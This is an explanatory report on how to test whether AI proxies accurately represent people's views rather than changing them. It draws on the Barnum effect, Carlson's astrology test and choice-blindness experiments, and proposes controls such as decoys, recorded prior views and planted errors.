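# How experiments tell whether an AI represented a person's view or changed it

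## Why saying "that is my view" does not prove accuracy

An AI proxy is a language model (a program that generates text) set up to state what a particular person thinks or would say. With enough material about the person, such as an interview, a questionnaire or some weeks of chat messages, it can write a paragraph in their name on whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Researchers are trying out proxies in public consultation, survey research and household decisions such as choosing an energy tariff. The terms "digital representative", "preference agent" and "digital twin" can all refer to much the same thing.

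*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) defines representation as making an absent individual's preferences present in a decision through a stand-in, and asks what makes a good representative. An obvious way to judge a stand-in is to show the person the text it wrote and ask whether it represents them. A person who answers "yes, that is my view" has endorsed the text. Endorsements are worth collecting because nobody else has the same access to what the person thinks. But people give them just after reading the text, and reading it may have changed the view they are comparing it with.

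### How an endorsement study runs

In the usual study, researchers gather material from a person, most often by interview. The proxy generates its output from that material, and the person rates the result.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) follows this order closely. An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task with some independence, interviews each participant about a policy topic and then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents. In a later questionnaire, participants answer the question "Did your AI agent represent your opinions accurately?" They also divide a budget among four priorities before and after the process.

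Other studies change one of the steps. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) replaces the interview with a month of casual chat with a chatbot, and a model then answers value-laden questions as it predicts the participant would. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where a proxy keeps a written memory of its user and can submit opinions while the user is away. The user can later edit an opinion, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it. Leaving it unchanged can therefore be mistaken for endorsement, but the user may never have looked at it.

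Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, adds a feedback loop. His 12 participants answered questions about household energy and then read their proxy's answers to the same questions. Where the answers differed badly, Fell added the participant's comments to the proxy's description of that person, and the proxy answered again. A high rating after this is hard to interpret because the researcher has already adjusted the proxy on the same questions the participant uses to judge it.

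### Accuracy and the view held before reading

Whether a proxy has done well depends on its job. Fell separates a model that acts for a person, which succeeds if the person feels well served, from a model that stands in as the person, which succeeds if it matches what they would actually say or do. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes a related distinction from political theory. A delegate repeats the views of the people it represents, while a trustee uses its own judgment about their interests and so could do its job while putting forward an opinion they have never held. Endorsement studies treat the proxy as a delegate, since they ask people whether the text is their view, not whether it serves their interests.

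A delegate's accuracy is how closely its output matches the person's prior view, which researchers record before the person sees any output. How closely the output matches the view the person holds after reading it is a separate measure, and it can be high even when the delegate got the prior view wrong.

An invented example shows how much a person's approval of a statement can differ from the statement's accuracy. Researchers ask a group of residents how strongly they support a charge for driving into the city centre, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The residents average 40. Their proxies then write statements on their behalf, which average 60 on the same scale. The residents read the statements and answer the question again. A second group of residents answers the question at the same two times but reads nothing.

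| Group | Average before | Average of proxy outputs | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read their proxy's output | 40 | 60 | 55 |
| Read no output | 40 | none | 42 |

When the proxies generated their statements, their outputs were at 60 and the residents were at 40. The residents then moved 15 points towards the text, to 55, which narrowed the gap from 20 points to 5. If a researcher asks the residents only at the end, the proxies look more accurate than they were.

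Reading need not account for the whole of that movement. Low and colleagues point out the same difficulty on their own site, where a change in a user's preferences could come from the deliberation, from something the user read or experienced elsewhere, or simply from the passage of time. The second group in the table is there to deal with this. It is an unexposed group: participants who answer the same questions at the same times but see no proxy output. They drifted from 40 to 42 without any help from a proxy, so the effect of exposure is the difference between the two changes:

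(55 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 15 − 2 = 13 points.

Exposure therefore accounts for 13 of the 15 points. If opinion was changing anyway, 42 may be a fairer target for the proxies, but the gap would still be 18 points.

The subtraction works only if the two groups would have drifted alike, which is why researchers assign people to them at random. The unexposed group should also sit through the interview. Otherwise the 13 points combine the effect of reading the output with the effect of talking about road charges for half an hour. Researchers can avoid recruiting a second group by measuring drift in the same people, on statements the researchers don't try to change, as in *The Neural Basis of Changing Social Norms through Persuasion*. But a change of mind on one statement may spread to related ones and inflate the estimate of drift.

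Group averages can also make a proxy look more accurate than it is. Suppose one resident stands at 20 and another at 60, and their proxies put them at 60 and 20. Both averages are 40, so the gap between them is zero, but each proxy is off by 40 points. To measure accuracy for individuals, researchers need to calculate the size of each person's gap and then average those gaps. In the report's worked example, the average individual error cannot be smaller than 20 points, but it could be much larger.

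When a view has several parts, researchers need a measure of distance that covers all of them. Anthis and colleagues compare budgets by adding up the absolute differences between the shares, halving the sum and subtracting the result from 100. If a person would give four priorities 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and a proxy gives them 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 20, half of that is 10, and the similarity is 90. They use the measure to compare a budget preference with a group's final decision, but it would work equally well for a person and their proxy.

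Even a perfect numerical match captures only a person's position, while their standpoint also includes their reasons and how strongly they hold it. Yun and colleagues therefore treat speaking as someone else as a matter of stance, degree and style. A proxy that places a resident at exactly 40 may still give reasons she would reject, or turn her hesitation into a firm refusal.

A serious objection to defining accuracy by people's prior views is that they may not have any. Fell notes that views on unfamiliar topics are often unsettled and depend on context, so no single survey provides a stable truth to score a proxy against. This is right, and it limits how precisely anyone can measure accuracy. If residents asked again a week later typically land 5 points away from their own earlier answer, a proxy's error of 5 points means very little, though an error of 20 is still evidence that the proxy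 was inaccurate. However rough the earlier answer is, the proxy's text cannot have influenced it, whereas it could have influenced any later answer.

### What else can produce a high rating

Fell describes three ways a person and a proxy can reach agreement. The proxy can move to the person, the person can accept or move towards the proxy's position, or both can happen. In the road-charge example, researchers could revise the outputs from 60 to 40, the residents could move from 40 to 60, or the two could meet at 50. The final gap is zero each time, and a resident asked then may well say that the text represents her.

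When the resident's position moves toward the statement, one explanation is persuasion, meaning that reading the output changed her position, whether or not anyone intended it to. A resident who leaned against the charge reads that it would speed up ambulances, comes to support it, and then recognises the statement as her own. This can happen even if the proxy has no instruction to argue, because a well-reasoned statement in someone's name gives them reasons to change their mind.

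Clarifying a person's half-formed view can look the same from outside as changing it. Fell describes a participant who opposed automated control of household appliances and realised, on reading the proxy's answer, that the objection was to control by a third party. It would be odd to call that a failure of representation, but it would be hard to prove that the participant had held the narrower objection all along, and a before-and-after score would shift in either case. These two explanations are probably the hardest to tell apart, since even the participant may not know which applies.

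People may also misremember what they used to think. A resident who answered 40 on Monday and 55 on Friday may sincerely believe she was at 55 from the start, and so report that the proxy captured her view and changed nothing. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, studied this kind of error by having people read a text, report their current beliefs and then try to recall the beliefs they began with. Low and colleagues suggest that users who revise an opinion should mark whether the proxy got it wrong or they changed their minds. This label would be useful, but it depends on users correctly remembering their earlier opinion.

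Other explanations require no change of view. One is generic acceptance, also called the Barnum or Forer effect, in which people accept a description as their own because it would suit almost anyone. "You want a fair solution, but you worry about the practical details" would satisfy most residents on either side of the road charge. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of fortune-telling with language models on Chinese social media, describes models generating plausible, adaptable text that users then apply to their own circumstances. Fell suggests that involving people in building a proxy could strengthen the effect, because they see the personalisation happen and have good reason to think the text is about them.

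People can rate a summary of their view too highly because it is well written. Suppose a resident stumbles through her interview and the AI summarizes her view in four clear sentences. She may be pleased with them and overlook that the AI described her as opposing a taxi exemption she supports.

A label saying who wrote a text can raise or lower its rating. One resident might rate a paragraph lower after learning that an AI wrote it, while her neighbour rates it higher because he thinks machines are impartial. Researchers study this effect by varying the label. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compares ratings of advice labelled "human", "AI" and "human + AI". *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every message and the researchers attached human and AI labels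 at random. Neither a high nor a low rating proves whether a proxy described someone accurately. Distrust of the label matters as much as trust, because it can lead people to reject a proxy that described them correctly.

People may also want to please the researcher. A resident who guesses that the friendly interviewer built the proxy might say that it did very well. In *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) used 450 interviews in Bangalore to measure this kind of bias in judgments of technology. Fell raises two related biases. People may judge something leniently because they helped to make it, and they may accept a statement that makes them seem more considerate than they were in the interview because that is how they would like to appear.

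### Four controls

Several of these explanations can operate in the same person at once, and no single control deals with all of them.

Researchers record the prior view by asking for the person's position, and ideally its strength and the reasons for it, before any proxy output appears. They keep the answer for comparison.

A decoy is an output that the proxy made for another person or that researchers made wrong on purpose. Participants see it as if it might be their own.

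A blind human-written comparator is a text that a person writes from the same material and for the same purpose as the proxy's output. Participants rate both texts without knowing who or what produced each.

Delayed re-rating means asking people for their endorsement, their view, or both again after days or weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a similar delay, collecting ratings before and after a chatbot conversation and giving another questionnaire 14 to 16 days later.

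## Personality readings and astrology: can people pick out their own description?

Psychologists were studying generic acceptance long before AI proxies existed. In one well-known classroom experiment, students all received the same personality description and praised it. A later test of astrology added decoys, and its problems are as useful as its results for designing a proxy study.

### One sketch for 39 students

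Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, recalls meeting a night-club graphologist, who read character from handwriting. The graphologist cited clients' agreement with their readings as proof that the method worked. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded.

Forer tested the idea on his introductory psychology class. He had told the students about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire on hobbies, reading and ambitions, and they asked to take it. Thirty-nine of them filled it in, and a week later he gave each one a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book. The statements included claims that the reader is self-critical, sometimes doubts past decisions, and is sociable at some times and reserved at others. He handed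 out the sketches on the day of a quiz, when the students had to sit two seats apart and could not compare them.

The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) gives the average as 4.3. The students also marked each of the 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 of them on average.

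Most of the students were probably right to accept the statements. For example, 38 of the 39 agreed that they tended to be self-critical, and they probably were. Forer compares such statements to noting that an animal has two eyes, which is true of every vertebrate and so doesn't help tell one from another. The students' mistake was to conclude that the questionnaire had revealed something about them. Only one student rated the questionnaire below 4. Even the student who liked the sketch least, accepting five statements and rating the sketch 2, gave the questionnaire a 4. Asking people how good their AI agent is, instead of whether a particular text is right, can lead them to make the same mistake.

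Forer also found that some students misremembered their ratings. Three weeks after he had explained the trick, he asked the 32 students who were present to write down the ratings they had given. Half of those who had given the sketch a 5 remembered a lower number, and no student remembered a higher rating than they had given. He thought they were protecting their self-esteem. Researchers therefore need to keep the original ratings instead of asking for them again later.

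### How much a high rating is worth

Of Forer's 39 students, 34 (87 percent) gave a 4 or 5 to a text written for nobody in particular. As a rough calculation, suppose a researcher thinks a proxy's output is equally likely to be an accurate, specific description or a generic one, and the participant then rates it 4 or 5. Even if accurate descriptions always earned a rating that high, it would be only 1 ÷ 0.87 = 1.15 times as likely with an accurate description as with a generic one. The researcher's confidence that the description is accurate should therefore rise from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

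The 87 percent comes from one class of students, who had reason to trust their teacher, a psychologist. The figure may well be lower for political opinions, since "you oppose the road charge" is easier to recognize as wrong than "you are sometimes self-critical". To find the figure for a particular study, researchers have to show participants a text made for someone else as well as the one from their own proxy.

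### Choosing one reading from three

*Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983) tested whether astrologers could describe someone's personality from a natal chart, which maps the positions of the sun, moon and planets at the person's birth. Carlson gave people other texts to compare with their own description. Nature published the paper in December 1985 as *A double-blind test of astrology*.

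Astrologers advised on the design, and 28 agreed to take part. They wrote their readings under fixed headings: temperament, relationships, education, career and current situation. They could not include advice, predictions, references to the chart or clues to the person's age. Participants, many of them students, had to document their time of birth. Carlson excluded people who strongly disbelieved in astrology and anyone who had already had a chart drawn up and might know what to expect.

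Each participant then received three readings, their own and two picked at random from other participants' readings, and chose the best and second-best fit. An assistant had replaced names with code numbers, so neither Carlson nor the astrologers knew whose reading was whose.

Someone who recognises nothing will still choose their own reading one time in three. The astrologers predicted that participants would manage at least half. That is a modest target. If a share *r* of participants recognise their reading and the rest guess, the expected success rate is

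*r* + (1 − *r*)/3,

which reaches one half when only a quarter of them recognise anything.

If 83 people guess, they make 27.7 correct choices on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Carlson decided in advance to treat a result as different from chance only if it was at least 2.5 standard deviations from that average. He had planned for 128 participants, which would have put the astrologers' prediction four standard deviations above chance, but dropouts left him with 83 and reduced the distance to 3.2.

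He also recruited a control group. Each control had the same sun sign as a participant, was born at least three years earlier or later, and saw the same three readings, none of which was the control's own. If participants chose a reading because it sounded typical of their sun sign, or because it was the most flattering, the controls should have tended to choose it too.

| Choice among three | Group | Correct first choices | Rate |
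|---|---|---|---|
| Astrologer's reading | Participants | 28 of 83 | 34% |
| Astrologer's reading | Controls | 42 of 94 | 45% |
| Personality-test profile | Participants | 25 of 56 | 45% |
| Personality-test profile | Controls | 21 of 50 | 42% |

For the controls, a "correct" choice means the text belonging to the participant they were paired with.

Participants chose their own reading almost exactly as often as they would have by guessing. The controls, who saw only readings about other people, scored 2.34 standard deviations above chance. This was just short of the threshold, and Carlson attributed it to statistical fluctuation.

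He had also asked participants to rate each section of a reading separately, but he threw those ratings out when he opened the first envelopes and saw that people had ranked nearly every section of their favourite reading first too. Forer had argued that people judge separate statements more reliably than a whole sketch. That may be true, but ratings given separately are still not independent of each other. A resident who likes the first sentence of her proxy's statement may then approve reasons she never gave.

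The chance rate of one third depends on how the experimenter picks the decoys. Carlson drew his at random from other participants' readings, so a decoy was as likely to be flattering as the genuine reading. If researchers write the decoys or have a language model write them, the decoys may be clumsier or more extreme than the genuine output. Participants could then rule them out without recognising themselves in the genuine text. A control group of people whom the genuine text doesn't describe would reveal this, because they would also choose it more than a third of the time.

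### A check with a description known to be correct

The participants' 34 percent is about three standard deviations below the 50 percent that the astrologers predicted. Despite this gap, Carlson refused to conclude that astrology had failed, because of the results in the last two rows of the table.

Participants had also taken the California Personality Inventory, a test with 480 true-or-false questions. It scores people on 18 scales, such as dominance and sociability, and plots the scores as a graph. Each participant later tried to pick their own graph from three. They chose correctly 45 percent of the time, but the controls picked the same graphs 42 percent of the time, even though the graphs weren't theirs. Carlson found no significant difference between the groups.

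These profiles came from the participants' own answers to an established test, so they were the closest Carlson had to descriptions known to be correct. If people cannot find an accurate profile among three, they might also miss an accurate astrological reading. Participants failed to pick out either one, so the experiment can't show whether the astrologers were wrong or people are bad at this task. If they had found their profiles but missed their readings, the readings would probably have been at fault. Carlson suggested that people may have missed their profiles because they struggled to read the graphs, avoided profiles that showed traits they disliked, or didn't know themselves well enough. At his request, Harrison Gough, who wrote the test, searched for any experiment showing that people could recognise accurate descriptions of themselves, and found none.

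This does not prove that people cannot recognise their own profiles. Only 56 participants attempted the task, and Carlson's own upper limit for their true success rate was 57 percent. By the formula above, more than a third of them could have recognised their profiles if the rate was that high. Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, also points out that a full written description is easier to understand than 18 labels with scores attached, so people who fail to recognise themselves in a graph may still do so in a written description.

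A proxy study therefore needs a known-correct description in the same form as the proxy's output. Researchers could write up a resident's answers about the road charge as a paragraph that matches the decoys in length and style. They should use fresh wording, or she may just recognize her own phrases. If most residents can pick out this paragraph but not their proxy's text, the proxy has probably misdescribed them. If they can't pick out either, the researchers have learned very little about the proxy.

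### The argument over the astrologers' own choices

Carlson based his case against astrology on a second experiment. The astrologers received a natal chart and three personality-test profiles and had to choose the profile that belonged to the same person. They were right in 40 of 116 cases, or 34 percent. They had predicted they would be right in half.

McGrew and McFall (1990), in *A Scientific Inquiry Into the Validity of Astrology*, objected that the astrologers' task was no better as a test. The participants had been unable to pick out their own profiles, and bad astrology could not explain that failure. Whatever made the profiles hard for the participants to use might also have caused the astrologers to fail.

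Their own experiment gave astrologers much more information. Six astrologers tried to match 23 people's birth details to files containing photographs, two psychological tests and answers to 61 questions about the person's life, which the astrologers had asked for. Guessing gets one match right on average. The astrologers got between zero and three, with a median of one, while a psychology graduate student who didn't claim to be an astrologer got three. The astrologers' confidence in their matches averaged 73.5 percent and had almost no relation to how many they got right. This design avoids the problem of self-recognition because nobody has to identify their own description. The result is evidence against the large effects astrologers claim, although six astrologers are too few to exclude a small one.

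Ertel reanalysed the 1985 data and found results more favourable to the astrologers. When he counted a first or second choice as a success, they succeeded in 86 of 116 cases, where guessing would give about 77 (p = .054). Their ratings of how well each profile fitted were also weakly related to the right answers (p = .04). He considers this too little to verify astrology but enough to make Carlson's verdict untenable.

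Ertel has a point about the method, since Carlson had planned to look at first and second choices together. But both new results use one-sided tests and come from the same astrologers judging the same profiles, so the second adds less support than a new experiment would. The reanalysis found no sign that participants could pick out their own readings. They put the right reading first or second 73 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the controls. Ertel suspects that the volunteers made too little effort.

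Carlson's results are too close to chance to support astrology, but some astrology advocates claim that they do. McRitchie (2010), in *Support for astrology from the 1985 Carlson double-blind study*, argues that the experiment had a skewed design and an illogical conclusion, and Currey (2011), in *U-turn in Carlson's Astrology Test?*, presents the data as new scientific support for astrology.

An astrologer who withdrew from the experiment complained that the three profiles she had to choose from often looked much alike, which can easily happen when the decoys are random. The same problem applies to proxies, whether or not astrology works. If two neighbours hold nearly the same view of a road charge, a resident who picks her neighbour's text has not shown that her own proxy misrepresented her view. Researchers can allow for this by measuring how far each decoy is from the participant's recorded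 position.

### Invented predictions from an AI

Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, repeated the classroom trick with an AI as one of the supposed sources. The 238 participants answered questions about their birth and personality and played a simulated investment game. They then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly from astrology, a personality test and an AI model. The researchers had prepared all the predictions beforehand. They randomly told half the participants that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other half that they were impulsive and would earn less than average. In Lee's examples, the three texts open differently and name different sources, but then make the same claim in the same words.

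The favourable prediction scored an estimated 5.10 out of 7 for validity when it came from the supposed AI. The astrology version scored 0.66 points lower, while the personality-test version scored about the same as the AI one. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, which puts the AI version at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), a paper on the same experiment, concludes that people found invented AI predictions highly believable, but that is true only of the favourable ones.

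Flattery is the obvious explanation for the gap, though participants may also have already seen themselves as rational investors. The experiment did not include a genuine prediction, so it did not measure how much higher an accurate one would have scored.

Participants who believed the astrology and personality predictions also tended to believe the AI one. Some people may just rate generously, and a proxy study can allow for that by comparing each person's rating of their own text with their rating of a decoy.

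### Two sets of scores, both rated 4 out of 5

Unlike the AI in that experiment, the one in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) had analysed the participants. Each of the 33 participants held 20 short conversations with a language model, on subjects such as a recent mistake or a favour someone had asked of them. A second model read the transcripts and scored the person on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Participants then filled in a standard 50-item questionnaire that measures the same traits, and rated the accuracy of both sets of scores.

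Both sets averaged about 4 out of 5 on every trait, with no significant difference between them. Yet the two methods' scores agreed only moderately, with correlations from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. A correlation of 1 would mean the methods ranked and spaced people identically, and 0 would mean no relation.

A randomly chosen stranger's chat score can serve as a decoy for comparison. If both sets of scores are put on a common scale with the same average and spread, the typical gap between a person's questionnaire and chat scores is √(1 − *r*) times the gap between that person's questionnaire score and the stranger's chat score, where *r* is the correlation. This ratio is 0.65 for extraversion and 0.79 for agreeableness. The chat-based agreeableness scores were therefore almost four fifths as far from people's questionnaire scores as a stranger's would have been, and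 participants still rated them about as accurate.

The questionnaire may be wrong where the two sets of scores disagree. It relies on self-report, as Matšenas and colleagues acknowledge, and people may reveal things in conversation that they would not report on a form. But large disagreements mean that at least one set of scores was inaccurate for many participants, and the average ratings did not show which. With only 33 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference in the ratings. Everyone did the chats first, so the order may have affected the ratings.

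The researchers describe no decoy profile. They could easily have had each participant also rate another participant's chat-based scores without knowing whose they were. If those ratings had also averaged close to 4, the high ratings participants gave their own scores would have been largely generic acceptance. A clearly lower average would have been evidence that participants could tell their own scores from a stranger's.

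## Survey answers secretly reversed: people defend views they did not give

Three Swedish psychologists tested whether people notice when a form they have just filled in comes back with the opposite of an opinion they gave. Opinions should be easier to check from memory than a personality profile. Someone who has just marked "completely agree" has a definite answer to remember, while few people have ever scored how agreeable they are.

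Two of the researchers had worked on the first experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that you didn't get what you chose. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a later paper on the same effect, participants failed to notice 87 percent of the swaps as they happened. Some justified their choice by citing features found only in the face they had rejected.

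### A questionnaire that changed on the clipboard

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, a test of opinions, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people walking through a park. Each rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether to forbid large-scale state monitoring of email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

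The questionnaire took up two pages on a clipboard. Some of the statements on the first page were on a slip of paper, lightly glued over versions with the opposite meaning. When participants folded the first page behind the clipboard to reach the second, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back of the clipboard and stayed there. When they folded the page forward again, their original ratings were beside the reversed statements. For example, a person who had given a 9 to "ought to be forbidden" now had a 9 beside "ought to be permitted".

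The experimenter asked participants to read three of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. Two of the three were reversed. After each one, the experimenter restated the position as a question ("so you do agree that...?") to make sure the participant understood what the rating meant.

Hall and colleagues counted a reversal as corrected if the participant objected on the spot, or if they said in an interview afterwards that something had felt wrong and could point to the statement. They left out 13 cases where the trick had failed, and all ratings of 5, since reversing a neutral answer changes nothing. This left 271 reversed answers.

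Participants corrected 47.2 percent of the reversed answers, mostly immediately. (The separate figures for immediate and later corrections add up to slightly less, 45.7 percent.) Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of their two reversed answers. Those who objected usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected a trick.

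People who accepted a reversed answer also argued for it. Three raters read transcripts of their explanations, without knowing the original ratings, and judged where each speaker stood on the same scale of 1 to 9. For reversed answers, the raters' judgments correlated at 0.71 with the position shown on the altered form. For unaltered answers, they correlated at 0.59 with the speaker's real rating. People therefore argued for views they had not given at least as consistently as for their own. Fifty-three percent of the participants argued at least once for the reverse of their original answer so clearly that all three raters agreed on it.

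### Strong and weak opinions

Some participants may have missed reversals because they had no real view to defend, but that probably doesn't explain every case. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was further from the middle of the scale, with a correlation of 0.25 for principles and 0.45 for current issues. Yet they missed 31.4 percent of the reversals even when they had rated the statement 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. The opinions in the undetected reversals were not especially mild either, since these reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points. Hall and colleagues had also asked participants how strong their moral opinions were in general, and the answers did not predict who would notice a reversal.

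The link between how strong an answer is and how often people detect its reversal may partly come from the method. Reversing a 9 moves it eight points, to 1, while reversing a 6 moves it only two, to 4. People may notice reversals of extreme answers more often because they hold those answers more firmly, or because the change is bigger.

A much larger replication leaves the same doubt. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues altered people's answers to political questions in Argentina shortly before a presidential election. In the online version, they moved every altered answer to just past the middle of a 100-point scale, so an answer of 100 dropped 60 points to 40, while an answer of 55 dropped only 15. Participants with opinions near the middle detected about a quarter of the alterations. The detection rate was more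 than 40 percentage points higher among those with the strongest opinions.

Online participants accepted 55 percent of 4,848 altered answers, and 56 people interviewed in the streets of Buenos Aires accepted 60 percent of 131. The Argentine study did not replicate a related Swedish finding that altered answers shifted people's voting intentions. No one interviewed in person switched candidates, and about the same share of online participants changed their voting intention whether or not the researchers had altered their answers. People can evidently accept a reversed answer on one policy without giving up a commitment that matters more to them. Testing whether the accepted view lasts requires a second measurement later.

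Strength of opinion therefore explains only part of the effect. Researchers who study proxies still have reason for concern, because public consultations often ask about things on which people have only mild opinions. People are most likely to miss a wrong statement of their view when they hold it mildly.

### Failing to notice and failing to object

Inattention doesn't explain well why participants in the Swedish survey missed the reversals. They read the reversed statement aloud, heard the experimenter repeat it, and then gave reasons for it. Time spent on the questionnaire was also unrelated to whether participants noticed the reversals. Online participants could more easily have clicked through without reading, but they were less confident in the altered answers they let stand, rating them 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength.

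Politeness is harder to rule out, because a participant may notice the change and say nothing to avoid embarrassing the experimenter. Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy by telling people there was no time limit and nobody would judge their opinions. They also interviewed people afterwards and gave them several chances to say they had noticed. At that stage, participants who had rated current issues claimed to have noticed only 1.4 percent of the reversals.

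The best evidence that people can notice a swap without saying so comes from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 64 participants chose between pictures on a computer, which sometimes showed them the picture they had rejected as if they had chosen it. With colour photographs, participants objected to 56 percent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 83 percent of the swaps they had not mentioned, and they rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. With black-and-white faces, they identified only 29 percent of the swaps they had not mentioned. Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the swaps they let pass. Participants' pupils also widened at swapped pictures whether or not they objected, as pupils tend to do when people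 are surprised.

Of the ten people who never objected to a swapped photograph, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture they hadn't chosen. This weakens a striking result from the Swedish survey, because people who argue fluently for a reversed view may still have noticed the reversal. But people may remember a photograph better than a number on a scale, so the two-thirds estimate may not apply to opinions.

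Trust in the experimenter also affects whether people report a mismatch. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Still, the online Argentines had no experimenter to be polite to, and they let nearly as many altered answers pass as the people interviewed face to face. Online participants may not be especially eager to please either. In one of the experiments in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, hints about the hypothesis changed what participants thought the researchers expected, but had no significant effect on their moral judgments. However, those participants were giving opinions, which may take less nerve than pointing out a mistake.

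In an endorsement study, a resident who misses an error and one who notices it but politely says nothing both give the same false "yes". The difference matters to researchers trying to prevent these answers, because a button marked "this is not my view" beside every statement could help people who notice errors but keep quiet, but would not help people who miss them.

### Checking the record instead of asking

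Suppose a resident reads her proxy's statement on the road charge and says, "Yes, that's what I told the interviewer." Her confirmation can't replace comparing the statement with the transcript. The people in the park had recorded their answers minutes earlier, and they still missed more than half of the reversals. Asking her to explain why the statement represents her doesn't solve the problem, because she may give good reasons for a view she never expressed.

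Unlike her, the survey respondents were looking at their own form with their own marks on it, which is strong evidence that the answers were theirs. A proxy's statement doesn't come with that evidence, so she may find it easier to say that the AI got her wrong. The Swedish figures are therefore a reason to check the record, but a poor estimate of how many errors she would miss.

Nor could any other published figure do that job, because the rates vary so much.

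| Study | What researchers altered | Alterations people objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | Moral opinions, on paper | 47%, including later claims |
| Rieznik and colleagues | Political opinions, in person | 40% |
| Rieznik and colleagues | Political opinions, online | 45% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Choices between photographs | 56% at the time |
| Grassi and colleagues | Choices between faces | 60% at the time |

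The rate was far lower in an experiment with AI text. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to choose the better of two AI responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected one as if they had chosen it. They objected to 9 percent of 200 swaps. Language models classified the workers' comments, counting only explicit remarks that the text was not the worker's choice as objections. The workers also had no personal stake in the responses. By contrast, Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which people caught almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam.

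### Planting errors among the proxy's statements

Researchers can plant errors in their own study to measure how often residents let them through. They change some of the proxy's statements to contradict the resident's recorded prior view, mix these with the unaltered statements, and calculate the share of altered statements that residents endorse.

For an invented example, suppose residents rate 500 genuine proxy statements and endorse 410 of them, or 82 percent. They also rate 100 planted errors and endorse 40. Assume for the moment that they endorse every accurate statement, and that they let through the proxy's own errors as often as the planted ones. If *a* is the share of genuine statements that are accurate, *e* the share of them endorsed and *m* the share of planted errors endorsed, then

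*e* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*m*, so *a* = (*e* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) = (0.82 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.70.

| Genuine statements | Number | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 350 | 350 |
| Inaccurate | 150 | 60 |
| All | 500 | 410 |

The proxy was right 70 percent of the time, not 82 percent, and about one endorsement in seven was false. The researchers can't identify the false ones from this calculation.

Residents will also reject some accurate statements. In the Argentine experiment, people wanted to change about 7 percent of the answers that nobody had altered. If *c* is the share of accurate statements that residents endorse, the formula becomes (*e* − *m*)/(*c* − *m*). With *c* at 0.93, estimated accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent. Researchers can measure *c* by also planting accurate statements written from the resident's recorded answers.

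The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as the proxy's real ones. A complete reversal is probably easier to catch than a missing exemption for taxis. If residents would let through 60 percent of the proxy's subtler mistakes, the first calculation gives an accuracy of only 55 percent. It would be sensible to plant errors of several sizes and calculate a separate rate for each.

A hundred planted errors also give only a rough rate. Because of chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 50 percent, which would put the accuracy estimate anywhere from 74 down to 64 percent. The range would be wider if each resident rated several of the errors, since some people let everything through. Giving each person more errors could also lead them to expect mistakes. In the photograph experiment, only 10 of the 41 people objected to the first swap they saw, and objections became more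 common with later swaps. A few errors per person, scattered at random among many residents, would better show how people read when they aren't expecting mistakes.

### Deception and debriefing

Planting errors in people's answers deceives them about their own opinions. Hall and colleagues had ethics board approval and written consent, and afterwards they showed each participant how the slip of paper worked. They thought participants might otherwise have kept some of the reversed attitudes. Wu explained the swaps in writing and let participants withdraw their data, which nobody did.

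In a proxy study, the debriefing should show each planted statement beside the resident's original answer, so that she can see which view was hers. This is harder in online studies, because participants who leave early can miss a debriefing that comes at the end. A third of the Argentine participants assigned to see altered answers left early. Researchers could send the debriefing separately to everyone who started.

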